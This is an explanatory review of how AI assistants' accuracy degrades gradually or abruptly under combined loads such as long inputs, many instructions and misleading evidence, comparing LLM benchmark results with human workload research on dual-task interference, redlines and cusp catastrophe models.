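# Gradual and sudden performance loss in AI assistants under combined pressures

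## What graceful and abrupt decline mean, and how they are measured

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. People ask assistants to search records, write code and give advice, often under poor conditions. For example, a claims handler at an insurance company gives an assistant a 300-page file and asks what date a customer first reported a leak. Most of the pages have nothing to do with the leak, and one note gives the wrong date because the colleague who wrote it misread a letter. The handler has a caller waiting, and tells the assistant that its first answer must be wrong and that there is no time to check. The assistant might cope with any one of these difficulties. Someone who relies on it also needs to know whether its performance declines gradually as the difficulties grow or holds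 steady and then collapses, and whether the three together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest.

*Load* means the amount of any demand on a person or model, including irrelevant text, extra instructions, misleading evidence and pressure. *Pressure* is a load that pushes towards a particular answer or action, such as urgency, authority or repeated disagreement. The handler's message is pressure. The irrelevant pages are a load but not pressure, because they don't support any particular date. Two or more loads at the same time are *stacked pressures*, even if some of them are not pressure on their own. Pressure can also arise without anyone writing it into a message. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes urgent wording in a prompt from the pressure that builds up during a task as the permitted ways of finishing it become slower, harder or impossible.

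An assistant's *context window* is the most text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports that context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens to over a million, so the whole claims file may well fit. The model may still fail to find the right date in it.

To measure the effect of a load, an experimenter varies its amount in steps, keeps everything else the same, and plots performance against the amount. This plot is called a *dose-response curve*, a term from pharmacology. *Graceful degradation* means that performance falls in small steps as load rises in small steps. *Abrupt degradation* means that performance changes little over a range of load and then falls steeply over a narrow one. The difference matters most near the redline, which is what researchers on human workload call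 the workload beyond which performance is no longer acceptable. A graceful decline gives some warning before that point, but an abrupt one gives very little.

### Four shapes

In a steady decline, each extra unit of load lowers performance by about the same amount. In a front-loaded decline, the first small amount of load causes most of the loss, and further load adds little. In a threshold decline, which is the abrupt kind, performance stays flat as load increases and then drops sharply. In an inverted U, some load improves performance, but more load reduces it.

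*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) found three of these shapes under a single kind of load, with the shape depending on the model. The study asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list, exactly as given, and lengthened the list from 10 words to 500. GPT-4.1 lost accuracy in roughly a straight line. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more, then declined and became less consistent from run to run. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply at the start, and declines of that kind levelled out at 7 to 15% accuracy.

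The point where the curves bend has changed a great deal since then. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, reran the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The rerun reproduced the old curves on three of the original models, but GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

Gao and colleagues measure how front-loaded a decline is by dividing the accuracy lost over the first tenth of the load range by the accuracy lost over the whole range. A straight-line decline gives a ratio of 0.1, and a threshold curve with a later sharp drop gives a ratio near zero. Their load was the share of a fixed-length input made up of *hard distractors*, which are passages on the question's topic that do not contain the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of questions, the ratio was 0.58.

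*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a threshold in a closely related model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model's F1 score (a measure of answer quality from 0 to 1) held at about 0.56 until the input filled 40% of the context window. It was 0.30 at 50% and did not recover at greater lengths.

Evidence for the inverted U is weaker. The idea comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, which holds that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. *StressPrompt* (2024) reports this pattern when older models are given prompts with stressful wording, but one of its main examples is a rise from 0.04 to 2.93 on a mathematics test, and both scores are close to zero. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), simulated agents had to pay an upkeep cost to stay alive, and they traded most when that cost was moderate. At higher costs, fewer agents were alive on an average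 turn, which may explain part of the fall in trade.

### How a score can create or hide a cliff

Suppose a task has 50 steps and every one must be right. If the assistant gets each step right with probability 0.99, it completes the whole task with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. If added load lowers the probability for each step to 0.97, the probability of completing the task falls to 0.97^50, or about 22%. An experimenter would report a loss of two percentage points if they scored single steps, but a loss of almost two thirds of the successes if they scored finished tasks.

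*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. That chance falls to one half after ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*) steps, which is about 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 23 when it is 0.97. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that *p* stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. In the paper's experiments, *p* did not stay constant, because models made errors more often as the task went on.

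Compounding makes a decline steeper, but it does not by itself produce a flat stretch before a sudden drop. For that, the error rate has to start very small and multiply as load increases. Suppose each equal increase in load makes errors ten times as common, so the error rate rises from 1 step in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Success on the 50-step task then falls from 99.5% to 95%, 61% and 0.5%.

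Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured both kinds of score. Fifteen models wrote short texts under one to twelve rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or a ban on one letter, and a program checked every rule. With eight rules, the models kept any given rule about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The curve fitted to full success is a plain exponential, although Vasileva calls the widening gap between the two rates a phase transition. The curve falls by about 31% of its remaining value with each added rule and has no flat stretch, so the decline is front-loaded. Raising the pooled 41% average to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, well below the measured 5.7%. One reason is that the average mixes models whose overall rates run from 16% to 80%, and the strong models contribute far more than their share of full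 successes.

A pass mark can produce an abrupt drop in measured performance without any compounding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a case in which the underlying score is continuous but the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a threshold. For example, if the score falls from 80 to 60 by two points per unit of load and the pass mark is 71, the first five results are passes and the rest are failures.

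Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models batches of 2 to 2,000 items and asked, for example, how many of the film reviews were positive. Success fell slightly for batches of about 20 to 100 and was below 20% for every model at 2,000. But only an exact total counted as correct, so a total that was off by one scored the same as a total that was off by a thousand. The spacing of the batch sizes also affects how gradual the decline looks. The sizes were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on, and a graph with that spacing gives the move from 2 to 5 as much room as the move from 200 to 500. On an evenly spaced axis, everything up to 200 items would occupy the first tenth of the graph, and the long stretch of gentle decline would look short.

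Averages can also do the opposite and hide sudden failures. If 100 questions each fail suddenly and completely at a different load, the first at load 1, the second at load 2, and so on to 100, the average falls in a straight line, by one percentage point per unit of load. If all 100 questions failed between loads 48 and 52, the average would fall sharply over that range. The claims handler, who has only one question, can therefore see a sudden failure even when the average declines smoothly.

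### The argument over sudden abilities

The same arithmetic came up in a 2023 dispute about gains in ability rather than losses. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, were absent from small language models and appeared suddenly and unpredictably as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. The chance of getting a whole answer of *L* tokens right is roughly the chance of getting one token right, raised to the power *L*. If the chance for one token rises smoothly with model size, the chance for a long answer stays near zero for a while and then rises sharply.

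Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with GPT-3 family models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, scores on the same answers improved smoothly. When they added test questions, they found that small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers limited their conclusion to some of the published cases and did not deny that a language model could acquire an ability suddenly.

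Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams throughout training. Performance began to climb at a tipping point, whether measured by accuracy or by two continuous metrics based on the probabilities the model gave to the answers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the index the 2023 paper used to detect jumps, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall short of its cut-off.

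The most informative reply comes from Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on sums longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the sums and a group that could not, and the split remained when they replaced exact matching with a continuous error measure. The average over all runs moved fairly smoothly with size, while a series with one run at each size could jump. This is the same pattern as in the example of the 100 questions, with training runs in place of questions.

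*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. Studies of these jumps vary a model's size or training, whereas a dose-response curve varies the demands on a finished model, so the studies cannot show that cliffs under load are real. Experimenters can still use them as a guide and score the same outputs with both an all-or-nothing measure and a continuous one, since a cliff that appears in both is more likely to be real.

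### Fitting a curve and counting the load

Judging the shape of a decline by eye from a few points is risky. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models seven different numbers of instructions at once, from 1 to 20, and fitted a straight line, an exponential and an S-shaped curve to the results. They compared the fits using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and repeated the comparison on resampled data. The S-curve, which has the flat start of a threshold decline, fitted best in 93% of resamples for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all of them for GPT-5-mini, but in less than 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On coding tasks the decline was closer to a straight line. They drew the instructions at random, and some pairs contradict each other (no answer can have both at most 50 words and at least 150), so part of the decline came from demands that no model could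 meet, which were more common in longer lists.

Twenty instructions are twice the load of ten only if the instructions are equally hard and do not interfere with each other. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) comes close to meeting these conditions by using rules that each tell the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The result can then be reported as the load a model handles at a fixed success rate. GPT-4o mini handled 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many when the words to replace were packed as densely as possible into the text.

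### Predicting the effect of two loads

An *interaction* is the gap between the effect of combined loads and the effect predicted from each load alone. Measuring one requires a *factorial design*, an experiment that tests combinations of several factors. Two loads require at least four conditions: neither load, the first alone, the second alone, and both. Combined loads are *super-additive* if they do more harm than predicted from their separate effects, so whether they qualify depends on the rule used to make the prediction. If A and B are accuracy under each load alone, and the baseline is accuracy under neither, the additive rule predicts a combined accuracy of A + B − baseline, and the multiplicative rule predicts A × B ÷ baseline.

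Suppose the insurance company tests its assistant on 100 questions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Short file, no misleading note (baseline) | 90 |
| Long file only | 60 |
| Misleading note only | 60 |
| Both, by the additive rule | 60 + 60 − 90 = 30 |
| Both, by the multiplicative rule | 60 × 60 ÷ 90 = 40 |
| Both, as observed | 35 |

The two loads together did less harm than expected under the additive rule but more than expected under the multiplicative rule, so an experimenter using the multiplicative rule would call their combined effect super-additive.

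The rules make different assumptions about which questions fail. Each load alone turns 30 of the 90 right answers wrong. If the long file and the note affect entirely different questions, 30 answers stay right, as the additive rule predicts. If the note turns wrong a third of the answers that are still right with the long file, 40 stay right, as the multiplicative rule predicts. Assuming that neither load ever turns a wrong answer right, a result below 30 would prove that some questions are answered correctly under each load alone but incorrectly under both. A result of 35 would not prove this, although a question-by-question count might still find such cases.

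When both loads do harm, the multiplicative prediction is always higher than the additive one, so a result is more likely to fall below it and be classed as super-additive. The two predictions differ by the product of the two losses divided by the baseline, which here is 30 × 30 ÷ 90, or 10 points. With losses of 3 points each, the difference would be a tenth of a point, and the choice of rule would hardly matter. With very large losses, the additive rule fails because it can predict an accuracy below zero.

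*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) applies the additive rule to coding prompts. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) applies the multiplicative rule to medical consultations and divides the observed accuracy by the predicted accuracy. It calls a ratio near 1 "additive", although its prediction is a product, so the word has different meanings in the two papers.

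## How people perform as workload rises

Much of the psychological research on how people cope with growing workload concerns pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers, who do several things at once and can cause an accident by neglecting one of them. Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow discussed graceful degradation in people in their 1975 paper, *On Data-limited and Resource-limited Processes*. They argued that people with too much to do often get a little worse rather than fail outright, because they can act on what they have worked out so far.

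Norman and Bobrow distinguished two causes of poor performance. A task is resource-limited if more attention or effort would improve the result, and data-limited if the quality of the information limits the result. Someone taking down a phone number from a voicemail while talking to a colleague will do better if the conversation stops, but that won't help if some digits are inaudible on the recording. Most tasks are resource-limited over one range and data-limited over another. A *Course Handout* on resource allocation theory describes Norman and Bobrow's curve. In its upper part, extra resources improve performance quickly at first, then more slowly, and then not at all once the data become the limit. As other demands take resources away, a person moves back along this curve, at first losing no performance, then a little, then more. Graceful degradation can therefore begin with a flat stretch,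 provided that the fall after it is gentle.

### From underload to overload

In 1996 Dick de Waard, who studied drivers, divided the range of demand into regions. At very low demand, such as on an empty motorway at night, drivers lose alertness and drive badly. They cope easily at the optimum, in the middle of the range. On either side of the optimum they drive just as well, but only by making an effort to stay alert when demand is lower or to keep up when it is higher. At still higher demand, effort is no longer enough and performance falls until it reaches a minimum, which de Waard called overload. Because drivers perform equally well at the optimum and on either side of it, measuring only the quality of their driving would not show which of them were comfortable and which were close to their limit.

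In Robert Hockey's 1997 account, people under stress maintain their performance on the goal that matters most to them by putting more effort into it. This causes strain and fatigue, and they take shortcuts and neglect smaller duties. They can also lower their standards. In a related model that Peter Hancock and Joel Warm proposed in 1989, people adapt to a wide range of stress but become unstable when stress falls below or rises above that range. In both accounts, compensation hides a gradual loss of spare capacity until people have no more effort to give, and their performance can then drop abruptly.

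The Yerkes-Dodson law is a poor guide to workload, although its inverted U resembles Hancock and Warm's curve, which has a flatter top. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose a white box over a black one by giving them an electric shock for each mistake. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the mice learned faster as the shocks grew stronger. A moderate shock worked best only when the boxes were harder to tell apart. Later psychologists restated the finding as a law about arousal and human performance. But arousal differs from workload, because a person can be frightened during an easy task or calm during a hard one. A claim that people work best at moderate load therefore needs its own evidence.

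Some of that evidence comes from monitoring jobs, in which people miss rare events because little else is happening. One explanation is that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little attention. Young (2021), in *In search of the redline*, summarises work on this theory but raises the possibility that both the theory and underload in general apply only to people who work with automation.

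### Two tasks at once

*Dual-task interference* is the loss in one task caused by doing another at the same time. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman explained it with a single pool of mental effort, which all tasks share. On that view, making one task harder should always leave less for the other. Experiments sometimes found that it made no difference. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, recounts how a comparison of more than 50 studies led him to propose several pools instead of one. Two tasks interfere less if they differ in any of four respects:

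- the stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or acting)
- the code (spatial or verbal)
- the sense (sight or hearing)
- the visual channel (focal vision, which recognises objects and text, or ambient vision, which senses movement and orientation across the whole field of view)

A simple version of the model turns this into a score from 0 to 8. Each task gets 0 for demand if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, so two tasks together score from 0 to 4. The pair then gets up to 4 more points for conflict, one for each respect in which both tasks draw on the same resource. Suppose a driver on a winding road receives a short instruction from a navigation system, either as text on the dashboard or as speech. These illustrative scores treat the driving as difficult and the instruction as easy:

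| Component | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of driving | 2 | 2 |
| Demand of the instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Same stage (both need perception and thought) | 1 | 1 |
| Same code (driving is spatial, the instruction verbal) | 0 | 0 |
| Same sense | 1 | 0 |
| Same visual channel (focal) | 1 | 0 |
| Total predicted interference | 6 | 4 |

Speech should therefore interfere less than text. A map on the dashboard would share the spatial code as well and score 7. The scores only rank the options, so a total of 6 does not mean one and a half times as much interference as a total of 4, and a designer cannot use them to determine whether the driver would be safe.

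Horrey and Wickens tested a slightly modified version of the formula in a driving simulator. In nine conditions, drivers used roads at three levels of difficulty while doing a second task presented by sound, on a head-up display or on a lower display. For each condition, the researchers measured how much performance on a task changed when drivers did it alongside the other task instead of alone. The formula accounted for 98% of the variance in how drivers responded to unexpected hazards and 92% of the variance in the second task. These high figures describe differences among the nine conditions, which are much easier to predict than the behaviour of one driver on one occasion.

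Wickens gives two reasons why the formula predicted lane keeping poorly. First, that version did not distinguish focal from ambient vision, and drivers can hold their lane with ambient vision while they glance down at a display. Second, drivers prioritized lane keeping, so the interference showed up in other tasks. The score does not include priorities, so it cannot predict which of two tasks will suffer. Outside the laboratory, people often set their priorities badly, for example when an interruption captures their attention or when they fixate on one problem and ignore the rest.

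Wickens also distinguishes demand below a person's capacity from demand above it. When demand is below the limit, the person has *residual capacity*, which is ability that the present task leaves unused. Whether tasks share resources matters much only above the limit, where performance breaks down. The simple score does not reflect this, because it adds the same points for conflict however low the demand is.

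The region a person starts in affects how stacked pressures combine. Suppose a driver has 10 units of capacity and the road takes 6. A conversation that takes 3 units does no harm, and neither does a difficult junction that takes 2. Together they bring the total to 11, and performance suffers. Since each load alone does no harm, the additive and multiplicative rules both predict no loss from the pair, so any loss is super-additive. If the road had already taken all 10 units, and every unit above the limit did equal harm, the effects of the same two loads would add. An experimenter could therefore find a strong interaction or none in the same person, depending on how much capacity was free at the start.

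### Spare capacity and the missing redline

Researchers measure residual capacity by giving people a small secondary task. Suppose a person has 10 units of capacity, the main task takes 5, and the secondary task needs 3. If the main task grows to 8 units, the person can still do it perfectly by giving it priority, but only 2 units remain for the secondary task, which becomes slower or less accurate. That decline shows how little capacity would be left for an emergency.

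Howard, Innes and colleagues (2021), in *Using Past and Present Indicators of Human Workload to Explain Variance*, tested whether such a measure predicts mistakes in the main task. Students tracked one or four of ten identical moving discs for 15 seconds, then said which ones they had tracked. Every few seconds a red square appeared above the discs, and the students pressed a key as soon as they saw it. The analysis covered 121 people and 9,772 rounds. People responded to the square more slowly when tracking four discs. Even with the number of discs held constant, slower responses went with worse tracking, and the relationship was in the same direction for over 95% of participants.

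Howard and colleagues found a small effect: a delay of a tenth of a second went with a 7.1% fall in the odds of tracking correctly, so a person who was right 90% of the time would drop to about 89.3%. More usefully, slow responses over the previous 60 to 90 seconds also predicted worse tracking, even after the researchers accounted for the score on the previous round. Response times on the secondary task therefore gave some warning that the main-task score did not.

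Watching side tasks for signs of strain works only if people put the main task first, which they don't always do. Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues (2020), in *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload*, asked 21 students to manage up to 16 simulated drones. The main task, which earned the most points, was to spot targets in the drones' video feeds. The side tasks were rerouting drones, fixing fuel leaks and answering messages. Under high load, the students' accuracy was 94% on the side tasks but only 64% on the main task. A supervisor watching the side tasks would have seen very few signs of strain.

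Even with measures like these, a person's redline is hard to locate. After decades of research, Young still calls redlines "elusive", and Wickens lists the lack of a single scale on which to draw one among the field's unsolved problems. This is partly because the available tools cover different parts of the workload range. Secondary tasks are designed to measure the spare capacity a person has below the limit. The multiple resource model predicts how much worse performance will be in one overloaded condition than in another, but not the level of performance in either. Ratings and physiological measures span the whole range but generally don't show which resource is running out.

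The position of a redline also depends on the person and on how strictly the experimenter marks the answers. McKendrick and Harwood (2019), in *Cognitive Workload and Workload Transitions Elicit Curvilinear Hemodynamics During Spatial Working Memory*, showed 13 people between 1 and 10 dots for one second and asked them a few seconds later to click where the dots had been. The average number of dots recalled rose more and more slowly, levelling off at about five when nearly nine were shown. The share of trials with no mistakes followed an S-shaped curve and was 75% at 4.4 dots, 50% at 5.6 and 25% at 6.8. The limit therefore seems to be near nine dots if it is set where average recall levels off, but below six if it is set where half the trials contain a mistake. Individuals had an even chance of a perfect trial at loads ranging from 3.7 to 7.1 dots. A second group of 17 people gave nearly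 the same curves. The average number recalled may be overstated at high loads, because a click counted as correct within 300 pixels of a dot, while dots could be as little as 150 pixels apart.

People's ratings of their own workload do not settle whether performance falls gradually or suddenly. Steven Estes (2015) had people rate the difficulty of remembering strings of digits and visual patterns of increasing size. The ratings followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Because the curve describes how loaded people felt and not how well they performed, its steep part is not evidence that performance collapses there. McKendrick and Harwood's participants also rated mental demand, and their ratings rose in a straight line, with no bend at the load where perfect trials became rare.

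### Collapse with delayed recovery

In Wickens's account, a person who goes over the limit should recover as soon as load falls back below it. The *cusp catastrophe* model describes a worse case, in which performance drops suddenly from good to poor and does not recover until load is well below the level that caused the drop. The mathematics comes from René Thom's work on sudden changes in smooth systems. Guastello, Boeh and colleagues (2012), in *Cusp Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue*, apply it to mental work by analogy with a loaded beam, which bends gradually if it is flexible but holds its shape and then snaps if it is rigid.

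The states in which performance can settle are solutions of *y*³ − *by* − *a* = 0. Here *y* is performance on an arbitrary scale, *b* is the person's rigidity, and *a* can stand for how favourable the conditions are, so that it falls as load rises. With *b* set to 3, the equation is *y*³ − 3*y* − *a* = 0. For values of *a* between −2 and 2 it has three solutions: a good state, a poor state and an unstable one between them. The person's recent history determines which of the two stable states applies:

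| *a* | Performance while load is rising | Performance while load is falling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (light load) | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 1.88 | −1.53 |
| 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| −1 | 1.53 | −1.88 |
| −3 (heavy load) | −2.10 | −2.10 |

As load rises, performance falls from 2.10 to 1.53 and then, more quickly, to 1 at *a* = −2. At that point the good state disappears and performance drops to −2. Easing the load to *a* = −1 or 0 barely improves performance. The poor state lasts until *a* = 2, where performance jumps from −1 to 2. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis.

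The two points where performance jumps are called folds. Chen and Chen (2017), in *Cusp Catastrophe Regression and Its Application in Public Health and Behavioral Research*, give the general condition for them as 27*a*² = 4*b*³. When *b* = 3, the folds are at *a* = ±2. When *b* = 1, they are closer together, at about ±0.38. When *b* is negative, there are no folds, so performance changes smoothly in both directions. The model can therefore describe gradual decline in one person and abrupt decline in another doing the same task.

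Whether people behave like this is much less certain. Guastello and colleagues had students match picture cards to riddles, first alone with the cards face up and then against an opponent with the cards face down. Some could win course credit, and some had a time limit. A cusp equation with anxiety as the measure of rigidity accounted for 53% of the variance in how much scores changed between sessions. Linear equations accounted for 5% of the variance in that change and 13% of the variance in the second score.

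That comparison favours the cusp for a reason unrelated to jumps. The cusp equation used the first score to help predict the change, but the linear equation for the change did not. People who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time, because part of any score is luck. If two sets of scores are unrelated and have equal spread, a straight line based on the first set alone accounts for half the variance in the change. In this experiment the first score was only weakly related to the second, so this effect could account for much of the 53%. The same paper tested a cusp model of fatigue on five measures, and a linear equation did better on three of them.

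Two pressures clearly interacted in the experiment. The time limit lowered scores among students who could win credit and raised them among students who could not. A test of the time limit alone would have missed this, because the limit's average effect was close to zero.

*Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue* (Guastello, 2020), a log of the laboratory's work, lists further studies of multitasking, security monitoring, financial decisions and teamwork. Nearly all of them favour the cusp over linear alternatives. The closest fit comes from a memory task in which 113 students compared each item with one they had seen or heard two or three steps earlier. The cusp equation for workload accounted for 98% of the variance. That figure does not demonstrate a jump, because the first score accounts for almost all of the change whenever scores vary much less in the second condition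 than in the first.

Ralph Alexander and colleagues criticized this regression method in 1992. A student thesis, *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences*, reviews a different way of fitting the model and concludes that current methods make it a "difficult, niche case" in social science. Researchers would have more convincing evidence if they raised load in steps, lowered it through the same steps, and found two separate groups of scores at the same load, with few in between.

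McKendrick and Harwood describe an early experiment with part of this design. Cumming and Croft (1973) had people repeat numbers aloud as they heard them, while the pace gradually rose and then fell. Performance suffered as the pace slowed. The cusp model predicts this kind of delayed effect from earlier load, but fatigue or a mistaken expectation about the pace could also produce it.

### Gradual and sudden increases

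If people adapt to load by adjusting their effort, a gradual increase might be easier to cope with than a sudden one. Devlin and colleagues tested this with the simulated drones. In one scenario, the number of active video feeds rose by one to three every ten seconds, from 3–5 feeds to 13–16. In another, it rose all at once. Each scenario repeated the cycle five times, with two minutes at high load per cycle.

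The speed of the increase made little difference. Students spotted targets slightly more accurately after the sudden increases, and the two scenarios did not differ in response times or in accuracy on the side tasks. Devlin and colleagues found only one earlier direct comparison of gradual and sudden increases, from 1995, in which participants also made fewer correct detections with gradual increases.

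The difference between changing and constant load was larger. When load was high, accuracy across all tasks was about 82% in both changing scenarios and 73% in a scenario where load stayed high throughout. When load was low, accuracy was 93% with gradual increases, 96% with sudden ones and 86% where load stayed low throughout. Devlin and colleagues suggest that changes in load prompt people to reassess how much effort they need. But every student did the constant scenarios on the first day and the changing ones on the second, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. Earlier studies don't settle how changes in load affect performance. Devlin and colleagues cite studies in which changes helped, harmed or made no difference, while McKendrick and Harwood conclude from an overlapping set that changes in either direction usually harm performance.

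The experiment provides little evidence for or against the cusp model. Load always fell back to its low level in a single step, so the students never passed through the intermediate loads on the way down, where delayed recovery would have shown up.

### How far the comparison with a language model goes

The distinction between resource limits and data limits applies well to AI assistants. An assistant that searches more thoroughly may find the date of the leak if it is somewhere in the insurance company's 300-page file, but more searching cannot correct the date if the only note that mentions it is wrong. If the argument about free capacity also applies, two loads that do no harm separately may do harm together, and testing each one alone would not reveal it.

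The secondary-task method can also be used to test AI assistants. A tester could add a small extra job to a prompt and see whether the assistant begins to neglect it before the main answer gets worse. But the extra job adds text and instructions, which might change the main answer, and like Devlin's students, the assistant may not put the main task first. The tester would need to score the main task both with and without the extra job. Later experiments in which models do two tasks at once show some of these difficulties.

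Wickens's four dimensions do not carry over directly to language models. They correspond to parts of the human brain, and a model that reads only text receives the file, the misleading note and the handler's demands through the same channel. Wickens also lists confusion between similar items as a cause of interference, as when two tasks both involve digits, and this seems more relevant to models. Effort has only a loose counterpart. Some models write out more reasoning when a question is harder, so the reasoning may grow longer while accuracy stays flat. Longer reasoning could be a warning sign, but a model may also write at length because it is repeating itself without making progress. Arousal has no established counterpart, so evidence for the inverted U in humans does not support the one that some studies claim for models under pressure.

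The comparison between people and models fails most clearly on fatigue. A model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) does not tire between separate calls. Without stored memory, a hard question in one conversation cannot affect the model's answer to an easy question in a new one. Delayed recovery can arise only through text that stays in the conversation or through notes and memories that the system saves and reads back. To check for this, a tester can raise and then lower the load within one conversation, and give the model the same loads in fresh conversations. If performance stays poor only in the continuing conversation, the retained text is the cause, and removing it should restore performance at once.

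## Irrelevant text and long inputs

Irrelevant text, such as most of the insurance company's 300-page file, contains neither the right answer nor a competing one. Ideally it wouldn't affect an assistant's reply, but it can do harm in two ways. The assistant may fail to find the relevant page, or it may have everything it needs and still reason differently because of the surrounding text.

### The same passage in a longer text

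In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on questions with different amounts of irrelevant text. For each question, they kept the same text of up to 256 tokens containing the answer and put passages from unrelated questions in front of it until the input reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They left out any unrelated passage that contained the answer. Each model answered 200 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in one passage, and 200 from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents. Only exact matches counted as correct.

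| Model and questions | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the loss on HotpotQA is nearly twice the loss on SQuAD, but the paper's results show a much larger gap. GPT-4.1 lost 27 points on HotpotQA and 6.5 on SQuAD, and GPT-4.1 mini lost 24.5 and 2.5. Most of the decline on HotpotQA also came early. GPT-4.1 lost 17 of its 27 points in the first 256 added tokens, which make up a seventh of the range.

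Dhara and Sheth offer a simple explanation based on attention, the weight a model gives to each token of its input. If a model spread its attention evenly over *L* tokens, the useful passage would receive a share of 256 ÷ *L*. Accuracy on questions that need *k* pieces of evidence would then be proportional to that share raised to the power *k*. The formula correctly predicts that accuracy falls fastest at first and falls more on HotpotQA, but it greatly overstates the decline. At 2,048 tokens the share is one eighth, so accuracy should fall to an eighth of its starting value on SQuAD and to a sixty-fourth on questions that need two facts. GPT-4.1 kept 90% of its starting accuracy on SQuAD and 53% on HotpotQA, so it does not spread its attention evenly.

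The comparison between the two sets of questions has a weakness, because a single 256-token extract may leave out some of the documents that a HotpotQA question requires. The models would then have to guess or rely on what they learned in training, and extra text might interfere with guessing more than with plain reading. Some of the larger loss on HotpotQA may therefore come from missing evidence rather than the extra reasoning.

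Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, tested 12 older models on longer inputs. They hid one sentence, such as one saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, in a text made of snippets from books, and asked which character had been to Dresden. The question and the hidden sentence share almost no words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The researchers removed book passages that might suggest another answer and ran 7,540 tests at each input length.

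GPT-4o scored 98.1% at 1,000 tokens, 95.7% at 4,000, 89.2% at 8,000, 81.6% at 16,000 and 69.7% at 32,000. Its loss per thousand added tokens shrank from 1.6 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens to 0.7 between 16,000 and 32,000, although on a graph where each step doubles the length, accuracy appears to hold and then fall faster and faster. Command R+ had the largest drop in a single step, from 66.3% to 39.5% between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but its accuracy was already falling before that and kept falling afterwards. None of the 12 models held steady and then lost most of its accuracy in one step.

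### Testing the cliff in Qwen2.5-7B

The main evidence for a sudden drop comes from *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, in which Qwen2.5-7B's score nearly halved as inputs grew from 40% to 50% of its context window. The study used 1,000 reading questions and left each text at its natural length. Half of the questions came from SQuAD, which has short passages, and half from NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts.

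The drop happened between about 52,000 and 66,000 tokens in a 131,072-token window, well beyond the length of the model's training texts. According to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026), Qwen2.5's developers trained it on inputs of up to 32,768 tokens, a quarter of the window, and used added techniques to reach the full length. One of these, YaRN, adjusts how the model represents each token's position and is off by default in the base model. It is unclear from the cliff study whether the researchers turned it on. If they did not, they were running the model on texts up to 3.8 times as long as those in its training, and a collapse somewhere in that range would be unsurprising. This does not explain the exact location of the drop, because performance held to 40% of the window, past the 25% covered in training.

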